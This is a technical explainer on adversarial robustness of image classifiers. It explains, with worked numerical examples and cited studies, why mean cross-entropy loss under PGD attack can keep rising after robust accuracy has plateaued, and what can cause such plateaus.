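# Why cross-entropy loss can keep rising after robust accuracy has levelled off

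## What do cross-entropy loss and robust accuracy measure under attack?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs, usually by a small amount. In image recognition, the setting of most of the research, an attacker can often make a good network mistake a cat for a dog by changing the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers tend to assess robustness by both accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under attack, and cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability it gives to the right answer. Most classifiers learn by minimising this loss.

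Cross-entropy loss and robust accuracy both get worse as the attacker is allowed to change the input more, but often accuracy stops falling over some range while the loss keeps rising. To explain this, we need to define exactly what each one measures, starting with a single image.

### Logits, probabilities and two ways to score a prediction

Suppose a classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and rabbits is given a picture of a cat. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, say 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for rabbit. It predicts the class with the largest logit, so it correctly predicts cat. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a negative margin means it is wrong. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which we count as an error, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025)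 do in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For the cat picture, the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for rabbit.

The simplest way to score this prediction is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over many inputs is the error rate, and one minus the error rate is the accuracy. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, which here is −log 0.665, or 0.408. It would be 0 if the classifier gave cat a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards 0. The loss doesn't depend on how the other 0.335 is split between dog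 and rabbit, although such a split can change the prediction when the true class has a probability below 0.5.

Even when accuracy is the goal, the zero-one loss is unsuitable for gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. If the cat logit slips from 2.0 to 1.9, the prediction is still cat and the zero-one loss is still 0. It stays at 0 until the margin runs out, then jumps to 1. Grosse's *Training a Classifier* points out that the gradient of the classification error is zero almost everywhere. The cross-entropy loss does respond to the same slip, rising from 0.408 to 0.442. A continuous loss optimised in place of the zero-one loss is called a surrogate loss, and cross-entropy is the usual choice. An attacker who wants to use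 gradients has the same problem when trying to raise the loss, and usually uses the same surrogate.

### The attacker's budget

An attack is a meaningful test only if the attacker is limited, since an unlimited attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that under this norm the attacker cannot change any individual pixel by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate.

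The size of an attack budget can only be interpreted if the norm is known. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would allow that change too, but it would also allow much larger changes to a handful of pixels. A budget can also be too large to be a fair test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, remark that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly.

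With the budget fixed, each way of scoring a prediction has a worst-case version:

- Adversarial loss at ε: for each input, take the largest cross-entropy loss that any allowed perturbation can produce, then average over the inputs.
- Robust accuracy at ε: the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues set out to minimise the adversarial loss in training. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write the worst-case zero-one loss next to it. The two formulas differ only in the loss inside the maximum, but the perturbation that maximises one loss need not maximise the other.

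In both definitions, the attacker has a separate, full budget for each input. Le and colleagues also study attackers who have a total budget for the whole data set and may use more of it on one image than on another. The per-input budget, which they call standard in robustness evaluation, is a special case of their framework.

Increasing the budget ε adds perturbations to the allowed set without removing any, so the true adversarial loss can never fall as ε grows, and the true robust accuracy can never rise. An input's distance to error is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on it, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers report the average or median of this distance as their measure of robustness. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance to error is greater than ε, and the robustness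 curve plots this share against ε.

### How an attack looks for the worst case

For a real network nobody can usually compute these worst cases exactly. The allowed set around one CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, and the loss over it is full of separate peaks. What people do in practice is search, and the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss. An attacker is climbing.)

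In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used, PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the original picture. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels, that is, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. It keeps only the sign of each of these numbers and moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of its sign. Then comes the projection: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack repeats this for a set number of steps. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, one step is

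x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ loss at x_now) ).

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter value, the steps take it to 105, then 107, then 109. That last value is out of bounds, so the projection sets it to 108. The pixel stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which may well happen because the other 3,071 values are changing at the same time.

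Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that methods relying on gradients alone would probably not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. This is decent evidence about the loss for the networks they examined, but less direct evidence about errors, because the attack searched for high loss rather than wrong predictions.

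An attack can bound the worst case from only one side. If PGD finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the classifier mislabel a picture, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If PGD finds none, one may still exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the average loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 results show how much the search can matter. Their network scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures. At a budget of 8, it scored 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. The network and budget were the same for all three attacks, so the network's true robust accuracy at that budget was at most 45.8%.

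Better attacks have reduced the problem but not removed it. On a more recent CIFAR-10 network, Le and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 58.39% under a tuned version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, and 55.54% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Carlini and colleagues preferred such proofs where they were available, but noted in 2019 that verifying even a modestly sized network was often computationally infeasible.

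### When the loss settles the prediction

The cross-entropy loss on an input is sometimes enough to tell whether the prediction is right. We write K for the number of classes and p for the model's probability for the true class.

If the loss is below log 2, about 0.693, the prediction is correct. A loss below log 2 means that p is greater than 1/2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, all the other classes together have less than 1/2, so none of them can match the true class. Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, give this short proof in an appendix. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) contains the same argument run backwards: if the classifier is wrong, some other class has at least probability p, the two together cannot exceed 1, and so p is at most 1/2 and the loss at least log 2. (It follows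 that cross-entropy divided by log 2 is never smaller than the zero-one loss, which is why people call it an upper bound on the error.)

If the loss is above log K, the prediction is wrong. The true class's probability p is then less than 1/K, so the other K − 1 classes average more than 1/K, and at least one of them is more probable than the true class. Le and colleagues reach the same threshold by asking how large the loss can be while the prediction is still correct. It can get arbitrarily close to log K as the true class's lead over every other class shrinks to zero.

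Both thresholds drop out of one inequality. Le and colleagues write the cross-entropy loss as log(1 + S), where S is a sum with one term for each wrong class, namely e raised to that class's logit minus the true class's logit. If the margin is m, the largest of these K − 1 terms is e^(−m), and the others lie somewhere between 0 and that. Therefore

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ cross-entropy loss ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)·e^(−m)).

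For a given margin m, the loss is near its lower bound when a single rival class has nearly all the remaining probability, and at its upper bound when all the rivals are equally probable. At m = 0, where the prediction changes, these bounds are log 2 and log K. With only two classes the bounds are equal, so the loss determines the margin. With three or more classes, the prediction can be either right or wrong when the loss is between log 2 and log K.

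Here is the cat picture again, with two altered versions whose losses both fall between log 2 (0.69) and log 3 (1.10):

| Version | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy loss | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.0 | cat |
| Altered, A | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.391 | 0.940 | 0.2 | cat |
| Altered, B | 1.0, 1.2, −2.0 | 0.440 | 0.820 | −0.2 | dog |

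Version A's prediction is correct even though its loss is higher. The model gives cat a low probability but splits the rest almost evenly between dog and rabbit, so cat still has the highest probability. In version B, the model gives nearly all the rest to dog, so it predicts dog.

The gap between log 2 and log K widens as the number of classes, K, grows. For 10 classes log K is 2.30, for 100 classes it is 4.61, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it is 6.91. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.002 and spreads the rest evenly is right with a loss of 6.21, while one that gives the true class 0.49 and another class 0.50 is wrong with a loss of 0.71.

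If PGD reaches a loss above log K on an input, it has found an error there. If the highest loss it reaches is below log 2, the classifier is right at every point PGD visited but may be wrong elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' statement that a small adversarial loss guarantees safety from every allowed attack refers to the true maximum loss, which PGD only estimates. The thresholds also don't apply to averages. Four inputs with losses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 2.50 have an average loss of 0.64, which is below log 2, but in a ten-class problem the fourth prediction must be wrong.

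As the attacker's budget increases in small steps for one classifier and one set of test pictures, the average cross-entropy loss at first rises and the accuracy under attack falls. The accuracy then reaches a plateau, a range of budgets over which it does not change, while the loss keeps rising. Both measures are computed from the same logits. Over the plateau, a larger budget still lets the attacker increase the loss, but no further prediction turns from right to wrong.

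## Why does the loss keep rising when accuracy has stopped falling?

When accuracy has levelled off, the loss keeps rising mostly because a larger perturbation budget pushes already misclassified inputs further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. It is easiest to see how fast the loss rises and when accuracy changes again in a two-class linear classifier, because a formula gives the exact worst-case perturbation without a PGD search.

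### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With two classes, one such sum is enough: w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. This sum is the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1. The margin is m = y(w·x + b), where y is the true label, +1 or −1.

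An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move each number in an input up or down by at most 0.1. If the input has four numbers with weights 4, −3, 2 and −1, and its true class is +1, the attacker lowers the margin most by lowering the numbers with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, all by the full 0.1. The margin then falls by 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. The same change is the worst for every input of class +1, and the opposite change is the worst for every input of class −1.

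A budget of ε takes 10ε off the margin, where 10 is the sum of the absolute weights. We call this factor L, the most that the margin can fall per unit of budget. L is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the largest value that w·δ can reach when the perturbation δ has size 1 in the attacker's norm. It therefore depends on which norm the attacker uses. Under the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, and L is the vector's Euclidean length, here √30 or about 5.48. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates, the best attack puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so L is 4.

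Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the ℓ∞ case to explain how changes too small to see can have a large effect. If the weights keep the same average size, L (here the sum of their absolute values) grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the budget for each input stays the same. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST data set has 784 pixels. Weights with an average absolute value of 0.05 would make L about 39, so an attacker who moved every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range could reduce the margin by 3.9. The three also trained a linear classifier of this kind to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% when the attacker could move each pixel by a quarter of the range.

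With two classes the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), as the previous section's bounds imply. The attack replaces m with m − εL, so the worst-case loss on one input is

log(1 + exp(εL − m)).

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) contains a short proof for the whole family of norms to which ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong. The logarithm and the exponential are both increasing functions, so whichever perturbation lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. For this classifier, then, an attacker who wants a high loss and an attacker who wants an error choose the same perturbation, which is not true in general. Theorists still start from the same formula, as *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) does for the ℓ∞ norm. (The version printed in the 2014 paper multiplies εL by y as well, which is right only for class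 +1. For class −1 it would have the attacker lowering the loss.)

### How fast each measure changes

The classifier stays right on an input as long as m − εL is above zero, which means m/L is greater than ε. The input's distance to error is therefore m/L, and robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with m/L above ε. Accuracy drops only when ε reaches the distance of some input. If no input has a distance between 0.3 and 2, accuracy can't change between those two budgets.

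Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give these distances for all three norms. Since L is the same for every input, switching norms multiplies all the distances by the same factor. The robustness curve stretches or shrinks, and a plateau in one norm is a plateau in the others. They also show that this fails for curved boundaries. For a classifier with a parabolic boundary, they placed points that all had an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 but various ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. The ℓ2 curve then has a single jump, while the other two go down in steps with flat stretches between them.

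For the loss, we differentiate log(1 + exp(εL − m)) with respect to ε. The result is L multiplied by exp(εL − m) / (1 + exp(εL − m)), and that fraction is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class on the attacked input. So, for one input,

slope of the loss = L × probability of the wrong class.

As the attacker's budget grows, the loss rises at a rate of L times the probability the model gives to the wrong class, where L is the margin the attacker removes per unit of budget. That probability is never zero, so the loss never stops rising. It is close to 0 when the input is far on the correct side of the decision boundary, exactly 1/2 at the boundary, and close to 1 when the input is far on the wrong side. The loss on a badly wrong input therefore rises by almost exactly L per unit of budget, because each unit of margin removed divides the true class's probability by about e,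 which adds about 1 to the loss.

Averaging over the data gives a slope of L times the average probability of the wrong class. On a plateau where few inputs are near the boundary, that probability is near 1 for the inputs the classifier gets wrong and near 0 for the rest, so its average is about the error rate:

slope of the mean loss on a plateau ≈ L × error rate.

A looser version holds whether or not inputs are near the boundary. The wrong class has probability at least 1/2 on every error and less than 1/2 on every correct prediction, so the slope must be between L × (error rate)/2 and L × (1 + error rate)/2.

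It follows that the loss rises fastest on the plateaus with the lowest accuracy. If accuracy has levelled off at 95%, the mean loss rises slowly, at about 0.05L. If it has levelled off at zero, the loss rises at nearly the full rate L. The slope also never decreases as ε grows, because a larger budget only ever raises the probability of the wrong class. A linear classifier's loss curve therefore can't flatten out at all, provided the attacker really can move every number by the full ε. (With pictures this eventually stops being possible, since a pixel can't be darker than black or lighter than white.)

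As ε increases, accuracy falls only when ε reaches the distance to error of some input. Most of the rise in loss comes from inputs whose distance is already smaller than ε, and the number of these inputs never falls as ε increases.

### Ten inputs, worked through

Suppose the classifier with L = 10 is tested on ten inputs, with margins 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 20, 20, 20 and 20. It gets all ten right before the attack. Dividing the margins by 10 gives the distances to error, which are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for two inputs each and 2 for the other four. The values below are exact worst cases, apart from rounding.

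| ε | Robust accuracy | Mean loss | Slope of mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.09 | 100% | 0.21 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.23 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.46 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.83 | 4.22 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.84 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 7.80 | 6.03 |
| 1.9 | 40% | 10.33 | 7.08 |
| 2 | 0% | 11.08 | 8.00 |

Accuracy stays at 40% from ε = 0.3 until ε = 2, while the mean loss grows more than twelvefold. The error rate on this plateau is 0.6, so the rule of thumb gives a slope of 6. The true slope starts at 4.22 because the six misclassified inputs are still near the boundary at ε = 0.3. Their margins are −2, −1 and 0 (two inputs each), so the wrong class has probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 respectively. By ε = 1 all six are far past the boundary and the slope is 6.00. Towards the end of the plateau the slope rises above 6 because the four inputs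 still classified correctly are approaching the boundary.

We can also divide each rise in the mean loss among three groups of inputs: those the model already misclassifies at the start of the step, those it starts to misclassify during the step, and those it still classifies correctly at the end.

| Step in ε | Already wrong | Crossing | Still correct | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.129 |
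| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.237 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.363 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.012 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.012 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.962 | 0 | 0.000 | 2.962 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 5.400 | 0 | 0.125 | 5.525 |

Accuracy falls by 20 points in each of the first three steps, and the two inputs that become misclassified each time together add 0.076 to the loss. Yet the loss rises nearly three times as much in the third step as in the first, because the inputs misclassified earlier keep adding to it. These earlier errors account for 0.41 of the total rise of 0.73 between 0 and 0.3, so even while accuracy is falling, more than half of the increase comes from inputs that were already misclassified.

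How much we attribute to crossing depends on the size of the steps. If we went from 0 to 0.3 in one step, all six inputs would count as crossing and would account for the entire 0.73. With ever finer steps, the crossing column would shrink to zero, because the loss doesn't jump at the boundary. The crossing inputs' 0.23 would move to the still-correct column, and the 0.41 would stay where it is.

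On the plateau, between ε = 0.3 and ε = 1, the six misclassified inputs produce practically all of the 3.97 rise in loss. An input that started with a margin of 1 is misclassified at both budgets, but its true class's probability falls from 0.12 to 0.0001, so its loss rises from 2.13 to 9.00.

The loss can also move before accuracy does. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.09 the classifier still gets all ten inputs right, but the mean loss more than doubles, from 0.098 to 0.209, because correct predictions lose margin. Two of them are about to become errors. The same thing happens at the end of the plateau. Between ε = 1 and ε = 1.9 the margins of the last four correct inputs shrink from 10 to 1, and at ε = 2 accuracy falls from 40% to 0%. But those four inputs contribute only 0.125 to a total rise of 5.525, so their effect is hard to notice in the mean loss.

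A rise in the mean loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs caused it. In the first step, the loss rises by 0.129 and the first two errors appear. Near ε = 1, increasing the budget by about 0.02 raises the loss by the same amount but causes no new errors. The loss on the plateau is also a poor guide to how long the plateau will last. If the last four inputs had margins of 200 instead of 20, accuracy would stay at 40% until ε = 20, but the mean loss at ε = 1 would still be 4.80.

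### How far this carries over to deep networks

The argument also holds with more than two classes, as long as the classifier is still linear. The true class has a lead m_j over each wrong class j, and the attacker can reduce that lead by at most εL_j, where L_j is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The distance to error is the smallest of the ratios m_j/L_j. By attacking class j alone, the attacker can make the loss at least log(1 + exp(εL_j − m_j)), so the worst-case loss still rises without limit as ε grows. But the exact formula no longer holds, because the worst perturbation against one class is usually not the worst against another. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that, in softmax regression, one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of all the classes at once.

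A deep network has no fixed list of weights connecting its inputs directly to its logits. The nearest equivalent is the gradient of the logits with respect to the input, which varies between inputs and along the attacker's path. If the gradient varies little over the distances that matter, each input has its own approximate L, and the loss on that input should behave much as described above.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reports early evidence for this from an MNIST picture of a 4 and a maxout network trained without any defence. It plots all ten logits as the picture is moved by varying amounts ε along a fixed direction, the sign of the loss gradient at the original picture. The logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear" in ε, and once the prediction was wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε while the logits became increasingly extreme. This is what the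 linear account predicts, although the evidence comes from only one picture and one network.

They also reported how confident such networks were in their mistakes. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. The true class therefore got at most 2.4% on average, so the mean loss on those mistakes was at least −log 0.024, or about 3.7. (The average of minus the logarithm can't be smaller than minus the logarithm of the average.) These inputs were well past the boundary. Not all networks are so confident when an attacker fools them. A radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only near a stored centre, got 55.4% of the digits wrong at the same budget, with an average confidence in its mistakes of only 1.2%.

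Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation more strictly. Many networks are built entirely from piecewise-linear parts, so along any straight line of inputs they are exactly linear on each of a finite number of segments. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every segment. A truly linear network would have one segment between an image and its gradient-sign counterpart, but they found many, and more than in a random direction. The gradients on the later segments differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

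That is a serious objection to the 2014 paper's thesis that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. It weakens the account of the loss less, because a logit's change along a line depends only on the gradient's component along that line, which can stay fairly steady while the gradients of individual pixels change a great deal. Still, we should not expect a deep network to have the constant slope of the ten-input example. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked pictures, had up to five times fewer segments than ordinary ones for the same change in input, so the linear approximation may be better for them.

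Part of this explanation also applies to nonlinear classifiers. After robust accuracy has levelled off, any classifier's true adversarial loss still rises whenever a larger budget lets the attacker further lower the true class's probability on at least one input, whether or not the classifier gets that input right. However, a deep network has no single L that determines how fast the loss rises.

### Small margins and the start of the curve

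Six of the ten inputs lie near the boundary and four lie far from it, and the gap between the two groups causes the plateau. Whether a real network has such a gap depends on how its margins are distributed. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured adversarial error in networks of the time, defined as accuracy on unaltered inputs minus accuracy under attack. As the budget ε grew from very small values, this error followed a power law, roughly A·ε^B, where A depends on the network. B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for PGD and for single gradient steps that raise the loss on the true class, but between 1.8 and 2.5 for a single step towards the class that the network had ranked least likely. An exponent near 1 means that doubling the budget about doubles the number of new errors. The pattern held for linear models, large ImageNet networks, adversarially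 trained networks, and a network that had learned randomly shuffled labels.

Their explanation has the same form as the m/L formula. For small ε they treated the logits as changing linearly, so each input's predicted distance to error is the largest logit's lead over a rival divided by the rate at which the attack reduces that lead. On the MNIST test set, the prediction matched the measured distance well when that distance was small and less closely when it was large. In more than 95% of the successful gradient-sign attacks with budgets below 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, the prediction changed to the class that had been in second place. They then replaced each input's rate with the average over the data, which gives all inputs the same L. On that approximation, the error at ε depends only on how many inputs have a lead smaller than some constant times ε. Leads near zero were about as common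 as slightly larger ones, so the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to ε.

In a large test set, some inputs always have tiny margins, so a real network's accuracy starts to fall as soon as ε rises above zero, unlike in the ten-input example, which has no errors until ε = 0.1. The ImageNet networks that Cubuk and colleagues studied lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.2, a fifth of one brightness step. On real data, the loss can still rise with only a small drop in accuracy, because many correct predictions lose margin while a few become errors.

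At larger budgets they saw the error level off and become insensitive to ε, and they suggested that a different mechanism might be responsible. Many of their curves came from attacks that take a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues had shown that such attacks can miss errors that PGD finds, so a flat curve from one doesn't prove that robust accuracy had stopped falling.

### Measurements on real networks

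No recent study seems to have plotted both mean cross-entropy loss and robust accuracy against ε for the same deep network. The closest is Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which reports attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network classified 91.6% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but under PGD with 20 steps and three random starts it classified none of the 10,000 correctly at either ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2. The linear account predicts that loss rises most steeply on this plateau at zero accuracy, but the study gives mean losses only for ε = 0.1, so it doesn't test the prediction there.

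The same experiments show a related effect within a single attack. Durgule recorded the loss and the prediction after every PGD step at ε = 0.1. For the ordinarily trained network, failures clustered sharply at the first step, but the mean loss kept rising over the following steps before it levelled off. The attack continued to raise the loss on images that the network already got wrong. These measurements track the loss against the number of steps rather than the budget, so they are analogous to the missing plot but can't replace it.

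The loss at one attack budget may be of little use for predicting accuracy at a larger one. The study compared two adversarially trained networks, one trained on attacks of size 0.1 and the other on attacks of size 0.2. At ε = 0.1, their mean losses were close (0.388 and 0.440, respectively), and so were their robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%). At ε = 0.2, their accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. The losses and accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because the losses come from 3,000 pictures that each network classified correctly before the attack, with one random start, while the accuracies come from the full test set. The results also cover only one small architecture and one data set.

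*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), an older paper, did vary the attack budget, but it tracked sparsity, a measure of how rare successful perturbations are, instead of the loss. It tested a standard ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero at a small budget ε, while sparsity approached zero much more gradually, so successful perturbations were still becoming easier to find after accuracy had reached zero.

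## What can make robust accuracy level off, and how can the causes be told apart?

A measured accuracy curve can go flat over a range of attack budgets for four reasons. Accuracy may have reached zero. The test set may contain no inputs whose distance to error falls within that range. The classifier may give nearly every input the same answer, attacked or not. Or the attack may be missing errors. Only this last problem makes the curve wrong, but the resulting curve can look just like a robust classifier's.

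### Accuracy has reached zero

An undefended network's robust accuracy usually falls to zero at a fairly small budget. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that an ordinary MNIST network classified 0.00% of digits correctly under PGD attack at both ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ten-input classifier reaches zero at ε = 2.

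A plateau at zero needs no further checking, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A plateau slightly above zero is more suspicious. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) showed in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* that the last few points of accuracy often come from a weakness in the attack, even when the network has no defence. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. It kept 7.11% accuracy against PGD with 5 steps, but less than 0.1% against PGD with 100. Another network kept 6.26% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which fell to 0.10% when they changed the loss used in PGD. On many of the images that had survived the original attack, the cross-entropy loss had been so close to zero that its gradient was useless.

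### No input has a distance to error in that range

The ten-input classifier's plateau at 40% comes from a gap in its distances to error. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, prove that even the best possible classifier can have a plateau like this. They consider two equally common classes of black-and-white pictures. Each class has a template, and each picture is a copy of its class's template in which every pixel has the same chance, below one half, of having flipped. The best classifier rounds each pixel to black or white and chooses the template that matches more of them. With an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5, an attacker can't push any pixel past the midpoint, so the error rate is the same as without an attack. At a budget of 0.5, the error rate jumps to one half, which is no better than guessing.

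The loss of such a classifier also stays flat on the plateau. The classifier receives only the rounded picture, so a perturbation within a budget below 0.5 can't change its logits, and the flat accuracy and loss curves are both correct.

Some real networks may behave a little like this. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argues that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network does not do much better than simply rounding the pixels. Mądry and colleagues trained that network at ε = 0.3 and found that its accuracy was at least as good at smaller budgets but dropped sharply just above 0.3. The Langevin study measured its accuracy as 93.71% at 0.3 and 0.02% at 0.4.

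In a test set of 10,000 pictures, a wide range of budgets should usually contain at least one distance, so the curve is more likely to slope gently than to be perfectly flat.

### The classifier gives everything the same answer

Suppose a digit classifier always predicts 1. It gets every 1 right and every other digit wrong, and no attack can change that. The distance to error is infinite for the 1s and zero for everything else, so the robustness curve is a flat line at the share of 1s in the test set.

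Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, seem to have produced such classifiers by accident. They retrained the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues ten times, with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and tested each version at its training budget. The version trained at ε = 0.3 scored 98.16% on unaltered digits and 91.14% under attack. The version trained at ε = 0.4 scored 11.35% on both. Every version trained at a larger budget also scored 11.35% on both, except the one at 0.7, which scored 10.28%.

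The digit counts in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) make the likely explanation clear. The MNIST test set has 10,000 pictures, of which 1,135 are 1s, so a network that always answers 1 scores exactly 11.35%. (These scores come from ten different networks, so together they are not one classifier's robustness curve. But each of the collapsed networks would have a flat curve of its own.)

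Training can end up at a constant answer because an attack can't raise the loss of a network that ignores its input. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image has a loss of log 10, or 2.30, at every budget. The loss is much higher if an attacker can make the network give a wrong digit high probability. The ten-input classifier, for example, has a mean loss of 11.08 at ε = 2.

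Adversarial training can stall because of the weights it starts from. Shaeiri and colleagues found that training on MNIST from random weights stalled above about ε = 0.35, and changing the architecture, the optimiser or the learning rate made little difference. But when they started from the weights of a network already trained at ε = 0.3, five more passes through the data produced a network that scored 98% on unaltered digits and 90% under a 200-step PGD attack at ε = 0.4. This overturned Sharma and Chen's conclusion that adversarial training could not succeed on MNIST above ε = 0.3.

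A model that predicts the same class for every input is easy to detect. Its accuracy is the same with and without an attack and equals the frequency of that class. Counting the predictions for each class confirms this.

### What the range of pixel values implies

If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey one. The classifier predicts a single class for that grey picture, and that prediction is wrong for every input from another class. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore can't exceed the predicted class's share of the inputs. This limit is 10% with ten equally common classes, and at most 11.35% on the MNIST test set.

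The mean loss has a limit too. Let q_k be the probability that the classifier gives class k on the grey picture, and π_k the share of inputs that belong to class k. Since the attacker can always choose grey,

adversarial loss at 0.5 ≥ −Σ π_k log q_k ≥ −Σ π_k log π_k.

The middle expression is the mean loss when every input is grey. It is smallest when the classifier's probabilities match the class shares, and it then equals the entropy of the labels, the expression on the right. For ten equally common classes, this entropy is log 10, or about 2.30. The network that ignores the picture and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has exactly this loss, so no classifier can have a lower adversarial loss than this network at ε = 0.5.

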